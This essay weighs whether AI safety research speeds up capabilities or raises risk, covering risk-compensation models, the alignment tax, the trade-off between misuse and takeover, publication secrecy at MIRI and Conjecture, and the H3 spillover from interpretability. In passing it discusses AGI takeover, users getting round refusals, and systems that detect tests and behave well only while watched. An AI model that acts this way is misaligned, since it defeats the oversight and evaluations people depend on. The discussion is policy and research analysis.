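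He proposed judging a project by its safety progress minus *X* times the acceleration it causes, where *X* is the harm from one unit of acceleration. Suppose one project yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, and another yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The second is better if 10 − *X* is greater than 1, so *X* must be below 9. The weak rule might allow the second project, but the strict rule would forbid it for any value of *X*.

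Much of the disagreement comes from the word "capabilities." Hendrycks distinguished making a model more valuable from making it more generally capable. For example, training an image classifier to resist attacks tends to make it less accurate on ordinary pictures, but might still help a company sell it. Hendrycks accepted that safety has commercial value and could bring dangerous systems sooner, but he considered this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He added that if every such effect counted against a project, people would have to stop discussing the dangers of AI, since discussion can also attract investment.

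That reply applies to a ban on anything commercially useful, which Hendrycks never proposed. It doesn't settle how large the commercial effect is compared with the safety gain. For a researcher choosing a project, that comparison matters more than how the commercial effect compares with that of full-time capabilities research. A more reliable classifier used in a million cars may attract a lot of money to the field even if it is no more accurate on ordinary pictures.

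Hendrycks also said he couldn't name a leading model that owed an improvement in accuracy to research on models' internal workings. This is reasonable evidence about the past, but such research could improve accuracy in the future. He acknowledged a similar possibility for robustness, writing that if work on resisting attacks became the best way to raise accuracy, many capabilities researchers would start working on it and safety researchers should move on to other topics.

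Christiano's replies have gaps too. He gave no value for *X* in the exchange, and no evidence that choices between 10 units of safety and 1 unit are common. He also did not explain who could be trusted to estimate *X* honestly, a problem that the strict rule avoids. He considered that rule too rigid because it treats a trade-off as a moral prohibition.

They also disagreed about what to blame for speeding up competition. Hendrycks argued that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with human feedback, had brought ChatGPT forward and drawn billions of dollars into AI. Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, free and open to everyone. He said Anthropic had trained a very similar system well before that and used it for research with almost no publicity. He thought critics should object when a company creates hype, not to the research that makes a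 product workable. This treats research and release as separate decisions, but a researcher inside a company may control only the research.

### Safety research on the newest models

AI developers go further and argue that they need to build and release advanced systems in order to make them safe. Altman said that OpenAI preferred to release weak and imperfect systems early and improve them step by step, so that people, institutions and governments could get used to the technology while the stakes were fairly low. He contrasted this with a company suddenly releasing an extremely powerful system. He thought the safest future was one in which very powerful AI arrives soon but then develops slowly.

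This claim comes from the head of a company that sells these systems, and it mainly supports gradual release. It doesn't show that OpenAI had to build more powerful models as fast as it did. A company could release each model gradually and still wait longer before training the next.

Christiano, who defends useful safety research, found the arguments from OpenAI and Anthropic for moving faster unpersuasive. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, he would rather safety researchers worked with existing models until stronger ones arrive, and he wanted experiments that reveal problems earlier. Building a larger model in order to study it advances capabilities more than research that does so only as a side effect, because capability is the aim. The benefit is also smaller than it looks, because researchers who get the model early would mostly gain a first go at the easy problems, which would still be easy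 a year later. He didn't think the case was clear-cut.

A researcher who waits for a model gets to the easy problems eventually, but one who avoids all work that makes AI systems more useful leaves those problems unsolved, or to be solved only by people with other priorities.

Some people would deliberately speed up the abilities that safety research needs. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* discusses arguments of this kind, including a proposal to bring forward the date when AI systems can fully automate safety work. But such a system would have to write code, design experiments and interpret the results, and a company could use the same skills to build its next model.

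### The alignment tax

A safety method doesn't reduce risk if developers don't use it. The *alignment tax* is the performance, time or money that developers give up to make a system safe. If a method makes a model slower or less helpful, a company that adopts it may lose customers to one that doesn't, and may then drop the method. A method that improves performance has a negative tax, and companies will adopt it even if they don't care about safety.

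*The case for a negative alignment tax* presents RLHF as an early example of safety work that also made AI systems more useful. It argues that the leading AI companies all adopted RLHF to some degree, probably because they needed it to compete and not out of concern about existential risk. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which reported that alignment training made large models more capable and that developers could combine it with training in special skills, such as coding, without making either worse. Anthropic was testing its own models, and the finding covers the methods and models of that time.

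On this view, companies adopt a safety method because of its capabilities externality. Suppose, for illustration, that ten equally large companies each contribute 10 points of risk, and that a new method cuts the risk from a company's systems by 30%. If the method is costly and only two companies use it, total risk falls from 100 to 94. If it pays for itself, all ten use it. Even if the added capabilities then raise every company's risk by 10%, total risk falls to 77 (100 × 0.7 × 1.1), a reduction of 23 points instead of 6.

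The argument can fail in two ways, which the same numbers illustrate. First, the ten companies might have developed an equally good and profitable method themselves a year later. Risk would then have fallen to 77 anyway, and the safety researchers could take credit for only one year of the reduction. A negative tax makes this more likely, because companies look hard for profitable methods.

Christiano's defence of RLHF has this problem. He argues that others would certainly have developed it eventually, which reduces his responsibility for speeding up AI but reduces his credit for making AI safer just as much. He answers that starting on RLHF earlier allowed earlier work on the methods meant to follow it. He also thinks the early start steered developers towards a cleaner and more flexible technique than the makeshift ones they might have used. Both are real benefits if true, though the disappointing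 results on GPT-3 make the first look smaller.

The argument also fails if the method fixes only nearly harmless faults. Suppose it stops a chatbot from giving rambling or irritating answers, and these account for 2% of the risk. With the same 10% increase from added capabilities, total risk rises from 100 to 100 × 0.98 × 1.1, or about 108. Customers would still like the product better, and every company would adopt the method. Wide adoption shows that a method is worth paying for, but customers mostly pay to remove faults they can see, and they can't easily see whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation that has not yet come up.

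RLHF can also serve almost any purpose, since it trains a model towards whatever its raters reward. They could reward a system for detecting and removing automated spam, or for writing spam that people think a human wrote. If RLHF is cheap and makes models better at their tasks, spammers have the same reason to adopt it as everyone else.

A government could require all companies to use a costly safety method, so that none would lose customers to a less careful rival. The adoption argument is therefore strongest where companies compete without such a rule, or where nobody can check whether they follow it.

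## How safety research can raise risk without adding capability

Defenders of useful safety work welcome a method that every company adopts, but more sceptical critics ask how those companies and everyone else will behave once it is adopted. A company may release a system it would otherwise have kept back, or build a riskier one, and criminals can also use a more reliable system. None of this requires a gain in general capabilities. The ratio of safety to capabilities can therefore improve while overall risk rises, because the ratio describes the system and much of the risk depends on how people respond to it.

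### Making a system safe enough to release

Safety research weakens two good reasons for companies not to release a powerful AI system that often goes wrong. Customers won't buy a dangerous product, such as a cleaning robot that could hurt babies, and the people who run the company don't want to die in a disaster.

A hypothetical AI system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if released, and there is a 30% chance that its developer will release it. Total risk is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Safety researchers then halve the chance of disaster if released to 10%. This reassures the developer, and the chance of release rises to 70%. Total risk rises to 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%.

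Total risk here is the chance of deployment multiplied by the chance of failure after deployment. It rises whenever deployment grows by a larger factor than failure shrinks:

deployment after ÷ deployment before > failure before ÷ failure after

In the example, deployment becomes 2.33 times as likely while the chance of failure only halves, so the overall risk rises. The risk would have stayed the same if the chance of release had risen only to 60%.

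Halving a system's chance of failure can't raise total risk if the developer was already more than 50% likely to release it, because the chance of release can't double without exceeding 100%. A tenfold cut can raise total risk only if the chance of release was below 10%. Safety research on systems that companies would release anyway is therefore unlikely to raise risk by making release more likely. This assumes that "deployment" means a single decision to release. If it means the number of people using the system, or the number of jobs they give it, there is no such limit.

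Safety research can make a company more likely to release a dangerous system because the company bears only part of the harm from a disaster, so it will accept more risk than is good for everyone. Suppose it releases any system with less than a 12% chance of failure, while a decision-maker who counted all the harm would insist on less than 1%. The company would not release a system with a 20% chance of failure, but it would if research cut that chance to 10%, so total risk would rise from zero to 10%. Further research that cut the chance to 0.5% would make the release worthwhile. The harm comes from research that brings the risk below the company's threshold but not below 1%, and critics who think AI safety is extremely difficult expect most research to have this effect.

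The concern is greatest for all-or-nothing failures. If harm shrinks gradually as systems become safer, each bit of safety research makes whatever companies release a little less harmful. But if a system stays harmless until it gains some new ability and then becomes catastrophic, research on its early faults can make it profitable without reducing the eventual danger.

The type of research matters too. Companies already have good reason to fix faults that keep a product off the market, so an outsider who works on those faults may change little, for better or worse. Theoretical research on much more powerful systems is less useful for current products, and no single company can keep the benefits to itself, so it is more likely to be work that nobody else would have done. It therefore seems safer, unless the theory also applies to systems just short of the most dangerous ones and solves the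 last problem keeping them from being profitable.

Competition can speed up or delay releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that companies may deploy too early when the first to market has an advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But a company may hold back to learn from its rivals' mistakes, in which case a safety improvement need not lead to a rush of releases. The arithmetic above considers only one developer. If that developer's improved system replaces a rival's system that fails twice as often, the extra deployment reduces risk.

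### When companies spend safety on performance

A company can also respond to a safety gain by building a riskier product. This is *risk compensation*: taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer, or makes it seem safer. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled it for AI in a working paper of August 2022. Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager to turn the model into an interactive tool, summarises it in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*. The summary opens with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

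In the model, companies compete to build a powerful technology. Each chooses how much performance and safety to aim for, and beyond some point it can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. Higher performance brings a larger reward if no disaster happens. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, so a company that doesn't change its plans will cause less risk. But because higher performance is now less dangerous, a company that wants to beat its rivals may raise performance until the gain in safety is gone.

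A much simpler calculation, with one company and invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Each point of performance adds 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster and earns the company one unit of profit if there is no disaster. Expected profit at performance *p* is *p* × (1 − 0.05*p*), which is highest at 10 points, where the chance of disaster is 50%. A safety breakthrough then halves the risk per point. Expected profit becomes *p* × (1 − 0.025*p*), which is highest at 20 points, where the chance of disaster is still 50%.

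A more cautious company might expect a disaster to cost it 10 units of profit on top of the lost reward. It would choose 5 points before the breakthrough and 15 points after, so its chance of causing a disaster would rise from 25% to 37.5%. The table shows what happens to both companies if performance is also capped for everyone.

| Highest achievable performance | Careless company: chance of disaster before and after | Cautious company: chance of disaster before and after |
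|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50% → 50% | 25% → 37.5% |
| 12 points | 50% → 30% | 25% → 30% |
| 8 points | 40% → 20% | 25% → 20% |

The limit matters because a company that has reached it can't turn further safety improvements into performance. Trager and his co-authors' model has a similar limit, a level beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. Small safety improvements may achieve nothing until companies reach that level, but further improvements then reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety research may be most useful when companies don't care about safety, since such companies are probably at the limit already. Companies that do care have been holding back on performance, and a modest safety improvement gives them a reason to stop holding back.

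The model includes other cases in which safety research helps. An improvement that works only at lower levels of performance reduces risk, presumably because a company loses the benefit if it raises its performance. Giving a safety improvement only to the leading company can also reduce risk, as can giving one to a company that is behind if the leader is already at the limit.

People who worked on these models disagree about how seriously to take the cautious company's result, in which safety research raises risk. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice. In the 2022 model, it arises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The invented example makes the first assumption and also assumes that profit rises linearly with performance, so it shows that the result is possible, but not how common it is.

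*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to use a technology that could harm both of them. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use a weak but well-understood version, or use a stronger and more dangerous one. In the model, safety improvements can raise risk by leading a state to use a stronger version. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always lower risk. That point comes earlier when the states are bitter enemies, because enemies are quicker to use the most dangerous version and so have less room to become more reckless.

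Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a related model around computing power. Each developer buys some and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety = *A* × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a score of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* represent how productive the spending is, α and β how quickly results grow as spending increases, and θ how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. In the main version of the model, if any developer causes a disaster, none of them gets the prize.

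If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, safety rises by about 19% when θ is 0.5, stays the same when θ is 1, and falls by about 29% when θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues accordingly found that cheaper computing makes identical competitors safer only when θ is less than α ÷ β. This result bears only indirectly on safety research, because developers use computing for performance as well as safety, but it identifies a quantity that people could try to measure. Jensen and colleagues also found that a very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful, while a smaller subsidy may do harm.

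*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. That lowers the alignment tax, but based on the models, competing companies might use some of the gain to take more risk.

In these models, developers deliberately choose a point on a curve. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that this describes some situations well and others badly. Lost usefulness is only one influence on whether a safety measure is politically feasible, and may not be the main one. A company that adopts safety measures because of a scandal or an internal argument may not recalculate how much risk to take each time safety requires giving up less usefulness.

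In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This supports the idea that competition makes people take risks they would otherwise avoid. It is weaker evidence about what they would do with a new safety method, because the finding concerns their position in the race and their opponent's behaviour.

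The usual comparison is with road safety, where a driver who feels protected by a seatbelt may drive faster. Modeling Cooperation mentions seatbelts and bicycle helmets as cases in which extra risk-taking normally cancels part of the benefit but not all of it, though it gives no figures. This is plausible for drivers themselves, because if a seatbelt halved the chance of dying in a crash, they would have to crash twice as often to cancel the benefit. Pedestrians are worse off, since the belt doesn't protect them and faster driving puts them in more danger. Most people affected by an AI disaster would be in the pedestrians' position. Drivers also aren't usually competing for a prize that goes to the fastest, as AI developers may be.

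### Obedient systems and harmful operators

A safety method can also increase risk without leading anyone to release a system earlier or aim for higher performance. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI with goals its designers didn't intend might take control from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An AGI that does what its operators want would instead give them that power, which they might use to set up a dictatorship.

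Long plans depend heavily on reliability. If a plot has ten steps that must all succeed, a system that carries out each step as intended 60% of the time will complete the plot about 0.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete the plot about 60% of the time, without needing any new knowledge. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the plotter can't retry. The same improvement would also help someone organising a vaccination campaign.

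Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this trade-off arises from the methods developers actually use, most of which can steer a model towards almost any goal. These methods include RLHF and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more or less honest. Researchers at Anthropic acknowledged that constitutional AI, a version of RLHF in which a model supplies the ratings, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off follows from the meaning of alignment, because an AGI that served the interests of every being that matters morally would take any potential victims into account.

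The danger also depends on who has access to the model. Ordinary users can try to trick it into breaking its rules, but they can use RLHF on it only if they are allowed to retrain it, and representation engineering only if they have access to its internal workings. The company can use both methods, as can anyone who steals the model or downloads it after the company publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

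Developers use the same methods to train models to refuse harmful requests, which should count in the methods' favour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that users keep finding ways round the refusals and that a small amount of further training can remove them. They add that a model without training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with. That seems right for complicated plots, but less convincing for misuse that needs only a single piece of dangerous information, which a badly aligned model might also provide.

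One argument for robustness research is that it could reduce the trade-off, because it makes a system's behaviour more stable without directly changing what the system is trying to do. If it worked well enough, it could stop users from tricking a model into helping them. Hendrycks favours robustness research for a different reason, which is that it seldom adds general capabilities. However, a very stable system with bad goals would be harder to correct.

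Their other practical suggestion is AI control, which tries to limit the damage a system can do even if it works against its developers. They consider this promising but difficult to implement without other drawbacks. They also suggest that systems might be less likely to try to take control if they follow habits instead of planning, or if their goals are limited in time and scope. They think building such systems need not make misuse more likely. By contrast, making a system easy to correct, a common aim in AI safety, also makes it easier for the wrong person to redirect.

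Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that much of this is speculative. Two early studies found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with a language model and those made with only the internet, although more recent reports from AI companies suggest that newer models do help. They don't conclude that researchers should give up on alignment. A method that reduced the chance of an AI takeover by 5 percentage points and increased the chance of catastrophic misuse by 1 point would be worth having. They ask researchers who publish technical alignment papers to include a short assessment of how malicious people could use their methods, which would at least encourage someone to estimate the added risk of misuse.

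### Passing a test that proves too little

A safety method that works, but not reliably enough, might give a false impression of safety and make people less careful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention this possibility but set it aside. It can happen even if everyone involved is honest and the method does what its inventors claim.

Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, half of them safe. Its safety test passes 95% of the safe systems and 30% of the unsafe ones, so 475 safe systems and 150 unsafe ones pass. A pass lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 50% to 24%. If the company wants to be 95% sure that a system is safe before releasing it, a pass doesn't justify the release.

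Now a new training method removes the faults that the test looks for but leaves deeper ones in place. The test then passes 90% of the unsafe systems, or 450 of them. If the company releases everything that passes, it releases three times as many unsafe systems as before, even though the rise in the overall pass rate from 62.5% to 92.5% looks like excellent progress. To avoid releasing more unsafe systems than before, the method would have to make two-thirds of them truly safe.

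Overconfidence is most dangerous when a system's remaining faults stay hidden until they do serious damage. A system that can detect when it is being tested might behave well in every test. A long record without accidents would also be poor evidence of safety, because companies would probably see such a record until the first catastrophe. Misleading claims about safety benchmarks make overconfidence more likely, but accurate ones can too if a manager takes "passed the test" to mean "safe to release".

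This objection applies more strongly to fixing visible faults than to safety research in general. A better test that passed only 5% of the unsafe systems would reduce unsafe releases from 150 to 25. Researchers who improve a training method can limit the danger by checking the method against tests they didn't use while developing it.

### Rules, liability and bad news

One response is to control deployment directly. If a regulator had kept the chance of release at 30% in the first example, halving the chance of failure would have cut total risk from 6% to 3%. Modeling Cooperation cites the lack of regulation as one reason risk compensation may be worse with emerging technologies than elsewhere.

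However, most safety rules don't hold deployment fixed. They let a company release a product once it is safe enough, so safety research still leads to more releases. This is fine if the rule requires the right level of safety. In the earlier example, the company was willing to accept a 12% chance of failure, and its system had a 10% chance. A legal limit of 1% would have kept the system off the market, but a limit of 15% would have made no difference.

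Liability can make a company less willing to take risks, because having to pay for the harm it causes gives it a reason to demand more safety before a release. This should work well for faulty cleaning robots. It works less well for disasters that would cost more than the company owns, and not at all for a disaster after which nobody could sue. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend clearer liability and independent risk assessments before deployment. They expect such measures to reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse, which many alignment methods may not do.

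Regulation can also go wrong. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), whose title warns against weak rules, presents a formal model and notes that laws differ in how they define base-model developers and the companies that build on their models. Jensen and colleagues point out that a country may under-regulate to get ahead of others. The main recent attempt at coordination in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary, so it can't be relied on to hold deployment fixed.

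Another reply is that some safety research lowers risk by making companies less willing to release their systems. If researchers show that a system has a 20% chance of failing when its developer had assumed 5%, and the chance of release falls from 70% to 30% as a result, total risk drops from 14% to 6% without any change to the system. Research of this kind includes tests for dangerous behaviour and Christiano's proposal to produce small examples of serious failures on purpose.

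Such findings might also slow a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies face a common risk of disaster. They race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Evidence of high risk could therefore discourage racing if both companies believe it, but research that lowers the risk could make racing worthwhile again. The model also suggests that companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide what their systems can do.

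The effect of a warning depends on how the company responds. The company may cancel the release, or it may fix only the fault the researchers demonstrated and release the system a month later.

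## The case for withholding some safety research from publication

Safety researchers can't control how companies respond to their work, but they can often decide who reads it. Some people think certain research should be done in private because capabilities researchers could use its ideas. A researcher could then take on a project that the strict rule forbids and withhold the dangerous parts.

The argument for withholding research concerns alignment work that might help capabilities by accident. People who want deliberate capabilities work to stop may still accept that alignment research has some side effects. Secrecy doesn't excuse deliberate capabilities work, since a company that keeps a new training method to itself can still use it to build a more powerful model.

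### Private by default at MIRI and Conjecture

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment, decided to keep most of its results private. Its policy, described in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, is to keep results internal unless staff decide to release them, usually because they expect a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI wanted to understand concepts such as "optimization" well enough to direct a very powerful AI system at a chosen task, but it couldn't tell whether success would also help capabilities researchers. Its theory might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks a lower and an upper bound for each number so that users know how large the error could be. This makes calculations safer to rely on but no faster, and MIRI would want to spread such a theory as widely as possible. But the theory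 might also resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of methods for recognising cats in photos, even though it isn't such a method itself. MIRI thought it could take five or ten years to find out what an insight leads to.

It also wanted its researchers to think more freely. When they expected to share their ideas, they tended to avoid any whose effect on capabilities they hadn't worked out, and they reported that brainstorming went further at closed retreats. This supports keeping early research private even if most results turn out to be harmless, though the only evidence is the researchers' own impressions.

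MIRI added that its worry about capabilities would matter less if AGI were close, because new theory would have little time to influence how developers build it. Anyone who now expects AGI within a few years therefore has less reason to keep that kind of theory secret than MIRI had in 2018. This argument doesn't apply to research on existing models, because developers can use the results straight away.

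Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out more detailed rules for infohazards, which it defines as information that could bring AGI closer by making AI systems more capable. Conjecture classifies each project as secret (only named people may know), private (only certain groups may know) or public. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Private work can become public only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

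The policy limits how many people know a secret because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all of Conjecture's secrets, there is a 74% chance that all 30 do. With 30 people at 95% each, the chance is 21%, and with five people at 99% each, it is about 95%. These figures assume that people leak independently of one another.

Conjecture's examples of dangerous leaks all concern training neural networks faster. They include code, new techniques, and even the news that Conjecture is interested in someone else's published technique. The examples are less useful for judging discoveries about how a model works internally, because it may be far from obvious how a capabilities researcher could use them.

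### The argument over publishing interpretability

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious kind, tries to work out the procedures a network has learned. It could reveal that a model is deceiving its developers, but engineers who understand a network may also find it easier to improve.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 post, begins with the case for publishing. Alignment probably needs many people who can build on one another's work, and newcomers and academics can't build on documents shared only among friends. Researchers also take more care with results that strangers will read.

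But the post also describes several ways a finding could help capabilities. It could improve a model directly, though the post reports that no known attempt to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. It could give someone else an idea for a better design, which had happened at least twice. And interpretability tools could speed up development by showing engineers whether a model has learned what they wanted.

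This record is less reassuring than it looks. The post argues that interpretability will probably become useful for capabilities as it becomes useful for safety, so its small effect on capabilities so far may only mean that it doesn't work very well yet. One contributor thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and expected that understanding to bring large capability gains. A few discoveries may also account for most of the effect on capabilities, in which case five harmless publications are little evidence that a sixth would be harmless.

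Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposed secrecy. He wanted a large field that included academics, and thought researchers should worry more about which projects to choose than about whether to publish them. Stephen Casper argued similarly that work too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. Nate Soares of MIRI's ideal was a large interpretability community that shared all its work internally but none of it with outsiders, and whose members promised not to use the results to advance capabilities.

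Participants drew opposite conclusions from the fact that capabilities researchers greatly outnumber interpretability researchers. One held that publishing must therefore speed up interpretability relative to capabilities, since a small field gains more from each new result. In a later debate, a critic argued that most people able to use a published result would use it for capabilities, which are also easier to improve than alignment. The critic's argument is stronger for a general insight into how networks learn than for a finding about, say, how a model represents deception.

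An academic at the University of Melbourne said that colleagues in his department were going to publish something anyway, and he would rather it was interpretability than ordinary capabilities research. A rule against publishing would probably keep people like them out of the field.

### What H3 took from research on induction heads

The best-known example of a spillover began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic. Most language models are Transformers, a type of neural network, and induction heads are parts of a Transformer that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head makes "sat" a more likely next word. The paper argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text in front of it.

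Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to improve state space models, a rival to the Transformer. Transformers rely on attention, which compares each word or word fragment (token) with the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, which takes less computation, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tests. In the induction-head test, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the associative recall test, it had to remember several pairs of tokens and, when shown one token, recall its partner.

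Existing state space models did badly on these two tasks, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to handle them. One component detects that a particular token has just appeared, and another keeps the next token in memory for the rest of the text. Multiplying their outputs with the current input lets the model compare tokens that are far apart. The table shows the test scores and results for larger models on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

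| Design | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not given |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

On its own, H3 nearly matched the Transformer, which suggests that the borrowed tests identified a real weakness. But only the hybrids, which kept two attention layers, beat the Transformer. In that form, H3 was just 0.2 points better than Gated State Spaces, an older design that had scored barely above the 5% expected from guessing when given the induction-head test. So most of the hybrid's advantage doesn't seem to depend on anything borrowed from interpretability.

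Fu and colleagues later trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). These predicted text better than Transformers of the same size and generated it 2.4 times as fast. The speed came from the fixed-size summary, which state space models already had before H3.

### Whether H3 changed later models

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post from September 2023, concluded that H3 and a successor, Hyena, would probably not bring advanced AI much closer. A commenter who had helped write the earlier post on publishing added that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model.

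That now needs some qualification. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, combined H3's design with a standard part of the Transformer and made what the model remembers depend on its input. They used the induction-head task to motivate and test this change. Their model with about 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size. The paper on a later design, Gated DeltaNet, is subtitled "Improving Mamba2 with delta rule" (cited in *The Query Knows What to Forget*, 2026). *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention as a finer-grained version of Gated DeltaNet that can forget some features faster than others.

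Developers have put designs of this general kind into large models. *SpectralShift* (2026) names MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, which uses Kimi Delta Attention. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the H3 hybrid first among designs that mix state space layers with attention. Research on induction heads thus plausibly contributed to working commercial models. None of these four models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they are not evidence about what those companies' leading models use.

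It's also unclear how much later these models would have arrived without the research on induction heads. Linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and helped inspire H3, dates from 2020, and researchers were already connecting it to older ideas about memory in 2021. The borrowed test was also too easy. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023), from the Stanford laboratory behind H3, reports on 17 language models and finds that gated convolutions, a family that includes H3, do poorly at recall on real text. The laboratory spent weeks devising a better test of recall, so architecture researchers could evidently do this sort of work themselves.

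More recent evidence is mixed. *Geometric SSM* (2025) still uses the induction-head test to compare new designs, and makes it harder by replacing the single marker with a sequence of tokens. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* goes further, claiming that long study of attention, including tokens that attract far more attention than seems warranted, has led to many fundamental improvements in models. But it counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, and secrecy among safety researchers wouldn't have prevented that analysis. It also calls for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. If that improvement is in general capabilities, the capability gain is the goal of the work rather than a side effect of safety research.

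H3 is a real spillover, but probably a small one, and it would have been hard to prevent. Anthropic's researchers would have had to foresee that describing how Transformers copy patterns would help people build a different architecture. The case that RLHF changed commercial AI is much stronger.

### What secrecy costs

MIRI expected its policy to have serious drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get less feedback from outside, and give donors less to judge it by. It could offset some of the recruitment problem but expected most of the other problems to remain in full. It still predicted that secrecy would speed up its research overall, because its staff would spend less time explaining themselves. Outsiders can't easily check that prediction, since the results that would confirm it are private.

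The lack of checking matters especially in interpretability, where a neat explanation of a network can be wrong. A small group that shares the same assumptions may miss an error that a hostile reviewer would catch, and a company might then rely on a faulty test for deception. Withholding results also leads other researchers to duplicate the work and leaves them less time to build on it.

Secret research also does little to persuade developers. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* accepts that MIRI had reasonable grounds for secrecy, but says it had very little credibility among machine learning researchers. The post argues that this matters because those researchers' attitudes affect whether governments and companies adopt good safety policies, and it suggests that MIRI should aim for a hit publication even if doing so risks advancing capabilities.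 Gaining credibility is a good reason to publish harmless ideas but a poor reason to release dangerous ones.

Researchers can reduce some of these drawbacks by sharing their work selectively. A participant in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* proposed invitation-only workshops. Trusted reviewers could check a result there, but a student in another country would probably not hear about it.

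### Deciding what to release

A researcher with a new result can ask who would gain from the details, how soon those people would find them anyway, and whether sharing them with only a few people would achieve most of the safety benefit.

Another example of a known kind of circuit (a part of a network that does one identifiable job) will mostly interest other interpretability researchers, so there is little reason to withhold it. A basic insight into why networks learn could help anyone who trains them, so it should go to a small group first. Capabilities researchers may learn little from a new test for deception, but companies could train their models to pass it. Its inventors could publish the method and withhold some of the test cases.

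Someone else will often find the same idea soon. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* gives about six months as a likely figure for mainstream work. Suppose a finding would save safety researchers three months of work if everyone could read it, and two months if only 30 trusted people could. Suppose it would also make AI progress 2% faster for anyone who had it. If others would find it in six months, publishing now would bring capabilities forward by 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 months. Under Christiano's guess that each month of acceleration loses ten months of safety progress, that would set safety back by 1.2 months.

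The table shows the net gain in months of safety progress. It uses Conjecture's figure of a 99% chance that each person keeps the secret, which gives a 26% chance of a leak. It also assumes that any leak happens immediately and helps only capabilities researchers.

| Choice | Others would find it in 6 months | Others would find it in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Share with 30 people, no leak | 2.0 | 2.0 |
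| Share with 30 people, 26% chance of a leak | 1.7 | 0.8 |

If others are six months away from the same result, keeping it secret is slightly better than publishing if nothing leaks, but slightly worse once the researcher allows for leaks. If they are two years away, sharing it with only a few is clearly better than publishing, even with the risk of a leak.

Researchers will rarely know these numbers, and they can't take back a published result. That favours sharing it with a small group first when in doubt. If nobody in the group can explain how a capabilities researcher would use the finding, the case for keeping it private is weak.

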